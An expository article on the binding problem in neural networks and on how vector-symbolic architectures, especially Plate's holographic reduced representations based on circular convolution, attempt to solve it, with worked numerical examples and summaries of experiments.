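# The binding problem in neural networks and whether vector-symbolic architectures resolve it

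## The binding problem in neural networks

The binding problem is the question of how a neural network keeps track of which pieces of information belong together. A network that receives a picture of a red square and a blue circle may detect red, blue, a square and a circle without registering that the square is red. The term comes from neuroscience, where it refers to how the brain combines colour, shape and movement into one perceived object. In artificial networks, the problem depends on the design, because some ways of encoding a scene permanently discard the pairings. Sentences raise the same problem, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same three words.

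Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs) are one family of proposed solutions to the binding problem. They represent every item, simple or complex, as a long list of numbers, and record a pairing by combining two such lists into a third of the same length. The field is also called hyperdimensional computing, which Kanerva introduced in *Hyperdimensional Computing* (2009).

### Patterns of activity

A neural network consists of simple units, each holding a number called its activity. The activities of n units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector of length n. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) starts with the most straightforward way to use the units, a local representation, which sets aside one unit for each thing the network has to represent. In a distributed representation, each thing has a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part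 in the patterns of many things, so a single number means little on its own.

Letting objects share units greatly increases how many a network can represent. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) compares separate and overlapping groups of units for objects that each activate M units out of D. If every object needs its own group, there is room for D/M objects. If the groups may overlap, there is room for as many objects as there are ways to choose M units from D. With 100 units and five active per object, separate groups can represent 20 objects and overlapping groups about 75 million. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over in part to the other. But because all these patterns use the same units, problems arise when two things are present at once.

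### What addition loses

The simplest way to put several patterns on one set of units is to add them, element by element. Suppose a network has four units and uses these vectors:

- red = (1, 2, 0, 1)
- blue = (0, 1, 3, 1)
- square = (3, 0, 1, 0)
- circle = (1, 1, 0, 3)

An object is the sum of its features, and a scene is the sum of its objects.

| Scene | The square | The circle | Whole scene |
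|---|---|---|---|
| red square and blue circle | (4, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (5, 4, 4, 5) |
| blue square and red circle | (3, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 3, 0, 4) | (5, 4, 4, 5) |

The two scenes have the same vector even though their individual objects have different ones. Changing the vectors' values or adding units would not help, because the order and grouping of terms never affect a sum: (a + b) + (c + d) = (a + c) + (b + d) for any four vectors. Later layers of the network cannot distinguish the scenes either, because they receive the same input for both.

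Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, illustrated the binding problem in 1961 with an example retold in *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* (Isbister, Eguchi and colleagues, 2018). A network has four output neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in the image, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the top half and one to any object in the bottom half. When the image contains a single object, the two active neurons give its shape and position. When it contains a triangle and a square, one above the other, all four neurons respond whichever shape is on top, so the output does not show which shape is where. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg later named this the superposition catastrophe. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) identifies "ghost"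 objects as its practical symptom. For example, the pattern for a red square plus a blue triangle fits a red triangle equally well, though no red triangle is in the scene.

Adding word vectors together loses information about word order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) first gives an example in which "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). This causes no problem here, but "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get the same encoding because they are sums of the same three vectors. Arithmetic and logic have the same problem, since 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P". Addition also fails to represent repeated items separately. Gayler's *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* notes that star + star is 2 star, which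 is a stronger version of one pattern instead of two stars.

Addition works when there is only one object. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, observe that if a vector c holds the single pair a + b, subtracting b recovers a without error. The method breaks down as more pairs are added. This helps explain how a network can do well on many tests without encountering the binding problem. According to *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015), most pattern-recognition benchmarks contain one prominent object per image, so there is no other object to confuse it with.

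Researchers disagree about whether the brain faces the problem in this form. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) treats binding as a consequence of how a particular visual system works. A system that analyses colour in one region and shape in another has to reunite them, but a system with a different layout might not. Some visual neurons do respond jointly to several features. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* cites experiments in which people see colours and movements in the wrong combinations, which would be surprising if nothing needed binding. The dispute matters less for artificial networks, because the ambiguity comes from how features are encoded, and a designer can choose a different encoding.

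### A unit for every combination

An alternative is a conjunctive code, which removes the ambiguity by using a separate unit for each combination of features. One unit responds to red squares, another to blue squares, another to red circles and another to blue circles. A red square and a blue circle together activate a different pair of units than a blue square and a red circle do.

The difficulty with giving each combination of features its own unit is the number of units required. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions need 30 units if each feature value has its own, but 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 if each combination does. A fourth feature with ten values raises these counts to 40 and 10,000. Even the modest test images of Hersche and colleagues, with 5 object types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions, allow 6,600 possible objects from 43 values. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations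 and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether there is a neuron for the combination "big, yellow Volkswagen" and, if so, whether the network set it aside in advance or created it on the fly.

Velik (2012), in *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts*, reviews the standard objection that the brain would run out of neurons if each combination needed its own, and that many of these neurons would stay silent for decades until their combination appeared. She also reports that Geoffrey Ghose and John Maunsell estimated how many neurons the visual cortex would need to represent all distinguishable perceptions, and concluded that the combinatorial explosion is not really a problem there. Their argument is weaker for language, where sentences can grow without a fixed limit.

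A network that uses a separate unit for each combination of features cannot apply what it learns about one combination to another, and adding units does not fix this. Suppose a network with the 1,000-unit code has to learn that red objects are hot. It has 100 units for red objects, one for each combination of shape and position. If training covers 30 of these combinations, only the connections from those 30 units change, because the code has no part that all red objects share. The network would treat a red star in a corner that was not in its training as if it had learned nothing about red objects. If the code had a separate unit for red, learning from one red object would apply to all 100 combinations.

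Researchers call this missing ability compositional generalisation, which means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. A closely related notion is systematicity. A system is systematic if being able to handle one structure means it can also handle others built from the same parts in the same way, so anything that can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a well-known attack on neural-network models of the mind on the models' supposed lack of systematicity. Kleyko and colleagues, following the computer scientist Tony Plate, treat systematicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a system's processes respond to the structure of an object and how independent they are of which elements fill that structure.

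Summing features reuses the same parts across all combinations but loses the pairings, which conjunctive units preserve without sharing any parts. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* mentions intermediate codes that represent each combination with a pattern over many units, where the patterns overlap. Kleyko and colleagues place VSAs in this group, with the added feature that a fixed rule computes a combination's pattern from the patterns of its parts, without training.

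### Roles and fillers

A rule of that kind needs a uniform description of what goes with what. The usual one divides every structure into roles, which are positions in the structure, and fillers, which are the items that occupy them. In McCoy and colleagues' example, the fraction 3/7 has the filler 3 in the numerator role and the filler 7 in the denominator role. "Dogs chase cats" has dogs as subject, chase as verb and cats as object. Hiratani and Sompolinsky use the positions left, middle and right as roles for a scene with a pink cube, a green pyramid and a red cylinder side by side.

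Each filler and each role has one vector. Binding combines a filler vector with a role vector into a vector for the pair, and unbinding uses one of the two to recover the other. For 50,000 words and 20 grammatical positions, this scheme needs 50,020 vectors, compared with a million for a conjunctive code, in which "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" have unrelated vectors. McCoy and colleagues cite this multiplication of vectors as a reason to doubt that language models store a separate concept for every word in every position.

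Let ∘ denote a binding operation. A scene with a red square and a blue circle is then represented as (red ∘ square) + (blue ∘ circle), and a scene with a blue square and a red circle as (blue ∘ square) + (red ∘ circle). These representations can differ as long as ∘ is not itself a form of addition. The tensor product, the best-known early choice for ∘, produces a result longer than its inputs, whereas vector-symbolic architectures keep the length fixed.

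Binding features directly to each other still leaves some scenes ambiguous, as Gayler shows with a little star beside a red star. Multiplication-like binding distributes over addition, so (little ∘ star) + (red ∘ star) = (little + red) ∘ star, which also describes one little red star. Gayler's remedy is to give each object its own label and bind that label to each of the object's roles and fillers. Object 1 then has the type star and the size little, and object 2 has the type star and the colour red. A binding operation does not determine what should be bound to what, and a poor choice brings the ambiguity back.

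### Similarity, bundling and long random vectors

To read anything out of a sum of vectors, a system needs a measure of how similar two vectors are. The dot product multiplies them element by element and adds the results. Dividing it by the magnitudes of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors). For red = (1, 2, 0, 1) and square = (3, 0, 1, 0), the dot product is 3, the magnitudes are √6 and √10, and the cosine is about 0.39. That is high for two unrelated things, and it happens by chance because each vector has only four numbers.

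Long random vectors are rarely similar by chance. Suppose each element of two n-element vectors is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. Each product in their dot product is then also +1 or −1 with equal odds, so the dot product has mean zero and standard deviation √n. Each vector has magnitude √n, and dividing by both magnitudes gives a cosine with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. That standard deviation is 0.01 at n = 10,000 and about 0.04 at the 512 elements that Hersche and colleagues use. An appendix to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the same spread for random directions in general and puts more than 99.7% of pairs within three standard deviations, which is between −0.03 and 0.03 at n = 10,000.

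Such vectors are also plentiful. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n, as *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) explains. By a standard bound, the chance that two random vectors with 10,000 components have a cosine beyond ±0.1 is below 4 in 10²², so a set of ten billion would most likely contain no such pair. A designer can therefore give each new item a random vector without adding dimensions, whereas a local code would need a new unit for each item.

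Near-orthogonality makes addition useful for bundling, which means adding vectors so that the sum stays similar to each of them. If a bundle holds k random vectors of length n, its cosine is about 1/√k with each member and around 1/√n with any other random vector. For red, square, blue and circle at length 10,000, these values are about 0.5 and 0.01, so a system can reliably list the four features present. As at length four, the sum is the same however the features are paired, so the system still needs binding to represent which colour goes with which shape.

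In a vector-symbolic architecture (VSA), Hersche and colleagues bind each object's features into a single vector that resembles neither the features nor any other combination of them, and then bundle the object vectors into one. If the scene contains a red square and a blue triangle, the bundle is similar to the vectors for "red square" and "blue triangle", but its cosine similarity with "red triangle", which is not in the scene, is close to zero. The bundle has the same number of dimensions however many pairs go into it. Hiratani and Sompolinsky count this as an advantage for a fixed population of neurons, but the pairs interfere with one another when the system reads them back.

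Random vectors suit unrelated items. They are a poor choice for crimson and scarlet, whose vectors should be similar, and Kleyko and colleagues warn that fully random assignment leads to no useful behaviour on many problems. Trained networks learn their vectors, which are not guaranteed to be random, but they do seem to exploit the same geometry. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the features inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes how a layer of n units may represent many more than n features.

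### Segregation, representation and composition

So far, we have assumed that the vectors for red and square are available. But a camera delivers pixels, which must first be turned into objects. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) include this step in the binding problem. They define the problem as the inability of networks to dynamically and flexibly combine information spread throughout the network. They attribute this inability to training, which fixes the connections that route information. They divide the problem into segregation, representation and composition.

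Segregation means forming objects from raw input. One example from Greff and colleagues is a photograph of two geckos on a branch, where both animals blend into their surroundings and the larger one appears in disconnected pieces. The right division depends on the task. A stack of chairs is one object for a person who wants to carry it, and several for a person who wants to count seats. Because useful objects vary so much, Greff and colleagues doubt that labelled examples alone could teach a network to find them.

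Representation means keeping several objects separate once the network has found them, and the superposition catastrophe is a failure at this step. Greff and colleagues also require the objects to share a common format. If a network learned one set of features for the first object and an unrelated set for the second, it would have no simple way to tell that both are green. Giving each object its own "slot", a separate vector with the same layout as the others, meets both requirements. Image networks have something similar in their grids of locations, as do language models in their separate vectors for each token (a word or piece of a word). But when slots are tied to locations, an object that moves may change slots and lose its identity. Another proposal is to have the units for one object fire in synchrony, though Kleyko and colleagues object that a pattern in time cannot go directly into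 long-term memory. Slots and synchrony are both alternatives to binding by algebra.

Composition means using these objects in larger structures. If a scale shows that a circle outweighs a square and a star outweighs the circle, a person can infer that the star outweighs the square without seeing the two together. To do the same, the network needs a relation, "heavier than", that it can apply to any pair of objects. It also needs to treat whole structures as parts of others, as with "Mary loves John" in "Bob knows that Mary loves John".

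Greff and colleagues also argue that the binding problem is the underlying cause of neural networks' failure to generalise as people do. That claim, about the networks of 2020, is much stronger than their division of the problem into segregation, representation and composition, which is useful whether or not the claim is true. VSAs bear most directly on representation. They supply operations for composition, but a system still has to select which ones to apply. The algebra doesn't address segregation, since it starts from vectors for items that something else has already picked out. Gayler, an advocate of VSAs, conceded a version of this point when he said that it was trivially easy to build a system that fills a fixed template, but that none yet existed that let the input determine the structure.

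### Six requirements

Taken together, these difficulties set six requirements for a full solution.

1. *Keep pairings distinct.* A red square and a blue circle must yield a different vector from a blue square and a red circle, by a margin larger than the noise in the system. The same goes for a little star beside a red star and a single little red star.

2. *Read the pairings back.* From the vector for Hiratani and Sompolinsky's scene, a system should be able to answer "what is the left-most object?" with the pink cube, and "where is the red cylinder?" with the right. A code could give every scene a unique vector and still offer no practical way to get the parts out.

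3. *Use the same filler vector in any role.* "Dogs" should have one vector, whether dogs do the chasing or cats chase them. Otherwise whatever the system learns about dogs as subjects has to be learned again for dogs as objects.

4. *Nest structures in a fixed size.* "Mary loves John" must be able to serve as a filler inside "Bob knows that …" without a longer vector at each level. Gayler considers tensor products impractical on this ground, because their size grows exponentially with the depth of the structure.

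5. *Handle new combinations.* Gayler takes from the linguist Ray Jackendoff the sentence "The little star's beside a big star" and counts roughly 130 elements and 160 relations in its full linguistic analysis. The parts are familiar, the whole is often new, and a listener assembles it in the time it takes to understand one sentence. That leaves no time to train on each combination.

6. *Form the bindings from raw input.* Starting from pixels or a string of words, the system itself must find the items, decide which belong together and assign the roles.

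## Binding by circular convolution

The tensor product keeps pairings distinct, lets a system read them back exactly and gives each filler the same vector in every role. But it grows with every level of nesting, as Gayler objected. Circular convolution compresses the tensor product to a fixed length, which introduces some noise when a system reads a pair back.

### The tensor product

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed this kind of binding in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack. To bind a filler to a role, a network multiplies every element of the role by every element of the filler and keeps all the products. For the role (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the filler (5, 2, 7), they form this table, with one unit per cell:

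| Role element | × 5 | × 2 | × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unbinding multiplies each row by its role element and adds the results. Here that gives 0.8 × (4.0, 1.6, 5.6) + 0.6 × (3.0, 1.2, 4.2) = (5, 2, 7). Each row is the filler times its role element, so the sum is the filler times 0.8² + 0.6², which is 1.

If the role and the filler each have only one active unit, only one cell of the table is active, and the result is a conjunctive code. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier network codes for structured data were special cases of the tensor product. One was the input code of NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English and used a separate pool of units for each of seven letter positions.

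To store several pairs, the network adds their tables. Suppose it holds a filler a in the role r = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a filler b in the role s = (1, 0, 0). Unbinding with r returns a + 0.8b, because the dot product of r and s is 0.8. If the roles were orthogonal, the b term would be zero. When roles overlap, Smolensky unbinds with a different vector, whose dot product is 1 with the wanted role and 0 with all the others. For r, that vector is (0, 5/3, 0). Unbinding with it multiplies the second row of the summed table, which is 0.6a, by 5/3 and returns a.

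Such unbinding vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. Recovery is then exact for every role in the structure. Linear independence requires at least as many role units as roles, and the network must compute the unbinding vectors from the whole set of roles.

Binding d vectors of length n with tensor products takes n^d numbers. With 512-element vectors, one pair takes 262,144 numbers. Using that pair as a filler in a larger structure takes about 134 million, and another level takes about 69 billion. Smolensky suggested capping the depth of nesting. The alternative is to compress the tensor.

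### Summing the diagonals

Models of human memory already used convolution, but most used a version that combines two vectors of length n into one of length 2n − 1, so repeated binding still lengthened the result. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1991) proposed the circular version, which returns a vector of length n. A longer paper of the same name (Plate, 1995) worked out its mathematics. "Holographic" refers to the method's similarity to holographic storage. "Reduced" comes from Hinton's idea of a reduced description, which compresses a whole to the size of one of its parts. Hinton had not given a concrete procedure for doing this.

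Circular convolution adds up the cells of the tensor product table along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. Number the rows and columns 0, 1 and 2. Cells whose row and column numbers add up to 0 or 3 go into element 0 of the result, those that add up to 1 or 4 go into element 1, and those that add up to 2 go into element 2. In the table above, the sums are:

- element 0: 4.0 + 4.2 + 0 = 8.2
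- element 1: 1.6 + 3.0 + 0 = 4.6
- element 2: 5.6 + 1.2 + 0 = 6.8

The bound pair is (8.2, 4.6, 6.8), which is as long as the role or the filler alone. For a role c and a filler x of any length n, the formula for t = c ⊛ x is

tⱼ = Σₖ cₖ xⱼ₋ₖ

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and an index below zero wraps around to the end of the vector. The operation follows the rules of ordinary multiplication. The order and grouping of the vectors do not matter, and c ⊛ (x + y) = c ⊛ x + c ⊛ y. In Plate, in *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations*, the result appears as a compressed conjunctive code, since each of its elements is a sum of products that a full conjunctive code would keep apart.

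Circular convolution reduces nine numbers to three, so it is not obvious that the filler can be recovered. The role (0, 1, 0) provides a simple example. Binding (5, 2, 7) with this role moves every element one place to the right, giving (7, 5, 2). Binding the result with (0, 0, 1) moves every element one place to the left, which returns (5, 2, 7) exactly. Here (0, 0, 1) is the approximate inverse of the role, which is formed by keeping the role's first element in place and reversing the order of the rest.

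Any other role is a weighted sum of such shifts. The role (0.8, 0.6, 0) adds 0.8 of the unmoved filler to 0.6 of the filler moved one place right, which gives (8.2, 4.6, 6.8) as before. Its approximate inverse, (0.8, 0, 0.6), adds 0.8 of that result to 0.6 of the result moved one place left, giving (9.32, 7.76, 10.36). This contains the original filler with a weight of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, from the parts that did not move or that moved right and then back. The parts that moved in only one direction have a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 each, so they add 0.48 times the sum of its two neighbours to each element. The first element, for instance, is 5 + 0.48 × (2 + 7) = 9.32.

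### Why the residue behaves as noise

In this example, the residue is large and all its terms are positive. Plate avoids having only positive terms by drawing the elements of each vector independently at random, with mean zero and variance 1/n. The squares of a role's elements then add up to about 1, so the filler comes back at nearly its original size. The residue consists of n − 1 shifted copies of the filler, each weighted by a sum of products of different role elements. These products are as likely to be negative as positive, so each weight has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n.

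The residue is still about as long as the filler itself, because each of its elements has variance (n − 1)/n², almost the same as the variance of the filler's elements. Increasing n does not change this. But the residue points in a random direction, almost at right angles to every stored vector. The recovered vector therefore has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true filler and close to zero with an unrelated vector. The system can easily identify the filler, even though the individual elements of the recovered vector are badly wrong.

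Other stored pairs also add noise. Nengo's *Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture*, the documentation for a library used to build brain models, uses the example of a scene with a red square and a blue circle. Binding (red ⊛ square) + (blue ⊛ circle) with the approximate inverse of "square" turns the first term into red plus noise. The second term becomes a combination of blue, circle and inverted square, which resembles none of the known vectors. This crosstalk is about as long as the vector for red. It lowers the result's cosine with red from 0.71 to about 0.58, and each further pair lowers it again, which limits how many pairs one vector can hold.

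### Convolution as multiplication

The Fourier transform makes it clear when unbinding is exact. It rewrites a vector of n elements as n complex numbers, called coefficients, each of which gives the strength and position of a wave of a particular frequency. The coefficient of x at frequency j is

Fⱼ(x) = Σₘ xₘ e^(−2πijm/n)

where i is the square root of −1. To find the coefficient of c ⊛ x, substitute the formula for convolution. The result is a double sum over terms cₖ xₘ₋ₖ e^(−2πijm/n). Now write m as k + l, where l = m − k. The exponential splits into e^(−2πijk/n) × e^(−2πijl/n), and the double sum splits with it:

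Fⱼ(c ⊛ x) = (Σₖ cₖ e^(−2πijk/n)) × (Σₗ xₗ e^(−2πijl/n)) = Fⱼ(c) × Fⱼ(x)

Wrap-around doesn't change the wave's value, because adding n to an index moves the wave through whole cycles. Convolution therefore becomes element-wise multiplication of the coefficients. Computing it with the fast Fourier transform takes on the order of n log n steps, compared with n² for the direct formula, and according to Plate this is faster when n exceeds 32.

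Each of a role's Fourier coefficients can be written as r e^(iθ), where r is its magnitude and θ is its phase. Binding multiplies the magnitude of the corresponding filler coefficient by r and adds θ to its phase. The approximate inverse reverses the order of the role's elements, which changes θ to −θ but leaves r unchanged. Binding and then unbinding therefore restores each of the filler's phases but multiplies each magnitude by the corresponding r². For the role (0.8, 0.6, 0), the three magnitudes are 1.4, 0.72 and 0.72, and their squares are 1.96, 0.52 and 0.52. The coefficient at frequency zero is the sum of a vector's elements, so we can check the first factor by comparing sums. The filler (5, 2, 7) adds up to 14, and the recovered vector adds up to 27.44, which is 1.96 × 14.

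The approximate inverse is exact when every r is 1. Plate calls such vectors unitary. The role (0, 1, 0) is unitary, which is why it returned the filler without error. Dividing each coefficient by its magnitude and transforming back makes any role unitary, provided all its coefficients are non-zero. This turns (0.8, 0.6, 0) into roughly (0.796, 0.518, −0.314), and the new role returns (5, 2, 7) exactly, apart from rounding. *Computing on Functions Using Randomized Vector Representations* (2021) criticises the original recipe of drawing elements independently at random, because the resulting vector is unlikely to be exactly unitary.

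An ordinary role also has an exact inverse, with magnitudes 1/r instead of r. It recovers the filler from a single pair perfectly, but it divides any noise by r, which can be close to zero. For example, the elements of the role (0.75, −0.65, 0) add up to 0.1, so its coefficient at frequency zero is 0.1. If noise has raised every element of the bound vector by 0.2, the exact inverse multiplies this error by ten, and each element of the recovered filler is off by 2, whereas the approximate inverse multiplies the same error by 0.1.

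Long random vectors nearly always have some weak frequencies. At n = 512, the smallest magnitude is typically around 0.06, so the exact inverse multiplies noise at that frequency by about 16. In a vector that holds several pairs, the other pairs count as noise too. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) gives this instability as the reason holographic reduced representations use the approximate inverse. *Geometric Analogue of Holographic Reduced Representation* (2007) makes the same point and proposes a different algebra, in which every non-zero vector has a stable exact inverse.

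Unitary roles remove the noise that a pair adds to its own recovery, but not the crosstalk from the other pairs in the sum. Only the vector used for unbinding has to be unitary, so a system can combine unitary roles with ordinary fillers. Making every vector unitary is harder, because bundling adds vectors and the sum of two unitary vectors is generally not unitary. Plate left open whether the advantages outweighed the extra constraint.

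### Clean-up memory

Even with unitary roles, querying a vector that holds several pairs returns a noisy vector. Before using the result in a further step, the system has to replace it with the correct vector, which it does with a clean-up memory. This memory stores every vector that the system may need to produce, compares the noisy result with each of them and returns the closest. If none is close, it can report that the query has no answer.

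This works because the bound vector needs only enough information to identify the items, and the clean-up memory supplies the rest. Suppose a system knows 1,024 items and stores three pairs of them in one vector. Identifying one item takes 10 bits, so identifying all six takes at most 60. Plate estimates that a vector of 512 numbers can hold three such pairs comfortably, although it could not hold accurate copies of six 512-element vectors.

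This makes the clean-up memory essential to the system, though it is separate from the algebra. The memory must already contain the right answer, and searching it takes more computation as the number of items grows. Plate stored the vectors in an array and computed the dot product of the noisy vector with each one. Searching a large vocabulary this way takes much more computation than binding or unbinding, and *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) proposes a faster method designed for Plate's vectors.

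### Sentences inside sentences

Plate tested the method on short sentences with vectors of 512 elements. The people, objects and roles were not independent random vectors. Each was a scaled sum of features, so that similar things had similar vectors. Mark, for example, was the sum of "being", "person" and a random vector unique to Mark, divided by √3 to keep the length near 1. The other people shared the first two components. The sentence "Mark ate the fish" became

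s₁ = (eat + agent ⊛ mark + object ⊛ the fish) / √3

where "agent" and "object" are the roles of the verb "eat". A structure like this, with a label and a set of filled roles, is called a frame. To find out who ate, the system binds s₁ with the approximate inverse of "agent" and compares the result with everything in the clean-up memory. Mark came first with a dot product of 0.62, followed by John with 0.47 and Paul with 0.41.

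John and Paul score high even though they are not in the sentence, mostly because their vectors share features with Mark's. Because of the division by √3, the right answer should score about 0.58 on average. Two thirds of Mark's vector is common to all the people, so each of the others should score about 0.38. For a new random choice of vectors, Plate calculates a probability of at least 0.996 that Mark outscores the three other people in the example, and 0.984 if there were a hundred others.

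The frame s₁ has the same length as the vector for Mark or the fish, so it can fill a role in another frame. "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" has s₁ as the object of "cause":

s₂ = (cause + agent of cause ⊛ hunger + object of cause ⊛ s₁) / √3

The system can extract who ate from s₂ in two ways. The slower way first unbinds the object of "cause", which returns a noisy version of s₁. The clean-up memory replaces the noisy version with the stored s₁, and the system then unbinds the agent as before. The faster way skips the clean-up and removes both roles at once, by binding s₂ with the approximate inverse of (object of cause ⊛ agent).

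| Query | Best match | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent of "Mark ate the fish" | mark 0.62 | john 0.47 | paul 0.41 |
| Object of "Mark ate the fish" | the fish 0.69 | fish 0.44 | food 0.39 |
| Object of "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" | "Mark ate the fish" 0.63 | "John ate" 0.46 | eat 0.43 |
| Inner agent, without intermediate clean-up | mark 0.27 | paul 0.23 | luke 0.22 |
| Inner object, without intermediate clean-up | the fish 0.39 | fish 0.24 | food 0.23 |
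| Object of "John ate" | food 0.07 | the bread 0.06 | object of "see" 0.06 |

The first answer is correct whenever the queried role is filled, but Mark's lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04 when the system reads the inner agent directly. Part of the drop comes from scaling, since the second division by √3 lowers Mark's expected score to 0.33 and the other people's to 0.22. Noise accounts for the rest. These scores come from a single set of vectors, so another draw could widen the gap or reverse it. When the queried role is not filled, as in the last row, every score is close to zero.

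Intermediate clean-up fixes the problem only if s₁ is already in the memory. A listener who hears a new sentence has no stored copy of its inner clause, so a system would have to build the clause and add it to the memory before using it. The direct method needs no such step, but its noise grows with depth. Even if the vector holds nothing else, its cosine with the original after binding and unbinding is about 0.71 with one ordinary random role, as above, about 0.50 with two different roles, and about 0.35 with three. Unitary roles avoid this loss. Order does not matter in circular convolution, so the object of an agent and the agent of an object can be indistinguishable if both levels use the same roles.

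The sentence vectors also differ when the same parts fill different roles. The dot product of "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" was only 0.33, compared with 1.01 and 1.21 for each sentence with itself. "John saw the fish" was closer to "John saw Mark", at 0.71, because John is the one who sees in both.

A system can therefore compare structures without taking them apart, but the comparison can miss differences in structure. Plate's study of analogy used 2,048-element vectors and averaged dot products over 100 sets of random draws. The test story was "Spot bit Jane, causing Jane to flee from Spot", where Spot is a dog. The same story about Fido and John scored 0.70 against it, and a version in which John's flight caused Fido to bite scored 0.47. But a story in which a cat bit a mouse and the mouse fled scored 0.39, as did one in which the mouse bit the cat and then fled. The comparison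 missed this difference in structure because the participants were not a dog and a person. Adding information about each participant's other roles to its filler vector raised the first cat-and-mouse score to 0.61 and left the second at 0.39. This remedy fails when two participants fill the same set of roles. If two dogs bite two boys, for example, it does not show whether each boy flees from the dog that bit him.

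### The decay of a stack

A stack is a list in which only the top item is accessible, and programs use one to keep track of unfinished tasks. Pushing adds an item on top, and popping removes it. Plate builds a stack from a single role vector p, which moves an item down one level each time the system binds it:

stack = x₁ + p ⊛ x₂ + p ⊛ p ⊛ x₃ + …

To push a new item, the system binds the whole stack with p and adds the item. To read the top, it sends the stack to the clean-up memory, which finds x₁ because binding has made the lower items dissimilar to their original vectors. To pop, it subtracts x₁ and binds the result with the approximate inverse of p.

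A push followed by a pop should leave the stack unchanged, but it multiplies the coefficient at each frequency by r², where r is the magnitude of p at that frequency. Since every push uses the same p, the errors compound. After three pushes and pops, the coefficient is about 11 times too large where r = 1.5 and 1/64 of its correct size where r = 0.5. If the stack holds a single item and p is long and random, pushing and popping other items reduces the stored item's cosine with its original to about 0.71 after one push and pop, 0.41 after two and 0.22 after three.

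Plate offers two remedies. One is to choose a unitary p, for which every r² is 1 and the lower items come back unchanged. The other is chunking, which gives a group of items its own vector and stores that vector in the clean-up memory, so that the system can replace a noisy copy with a clean one. For example, the sequence a to h might become the chunks abc, de and fgh. Smolensky proves that pushing and popping with tensor products can be exact if every position in the stack has its own linearly independent role, but a stack without a depth limit then needs an unlimited number of units.

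### When a network learns through the algebra

Everything so far has relied on random vectors. Plate accepted that most vectors produced by the senses would not meet the conditions for circular convolution, and suggested a separate memory to translate them into vectors that did. He also showed that a network could be trained through a convolution step, because the error signals that adjust its connections can pass backwards through that step. Such training proved difficult for queries that unbind from large sums.

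Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, traced the difficulty to unstable inverses and forced the vectors to be unitary with the projection described above, which divides every Fourier coefficient by its magnitude. They report that ordinary random vectors were hard to use with more than ten pairs in a sum, and that the projection raised the number of pairs that could be queried accurately by a factor of up to 100. With 1,024 pairs in 256 dimensions, the average response stayed near 1 for pairs that were present and near 0 for pairs that were absent, but individual responses for the two groups began to overlap at about 512 pairs. The gain is surprisingly large, because by Plate's analysis the approximate inverse of a random vector adds only about as much noise as one more pair would. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from avoiding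 divisions by small magnitudes.

Ganesan and colleagues mainly tested a task in which a network has to pick the few labels that apply to a text or product from a list of up to 670,091. A standard network has one output unit for each label. They instead gave every label a random unitary vector and trained the network to output a single vector of 400 or 3,000 elements. They built the target by binding the sum of the correct labels' vectors to a vector for "present" and the sum of all the others to a vector for "absent". To read the output, the system unbinds "present" and compares the result with each label's vector. Training the network to match the target element by element led to random guessing, because most of the target was crosstalk. The network learned only when the training score measured whether queries returned the right labels.

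Performance was at chance on all eight datasets without the projection. With it, results were mixed compared with a standard output layer. The share of top guesses that were correct rose from 46.4% to 60.3% on a dataset with 159 labels, and from 21.8% to 44.9% on one with about 205,000 labels. On the largest dataset it fell from 34.6% to 19.9%, although the output layer had 99.55% fewer parameters than the standard one. These tests show that training can work through circular convolution, but they do not involve nesting, and the structure has only two roles, both chosen by the designers.

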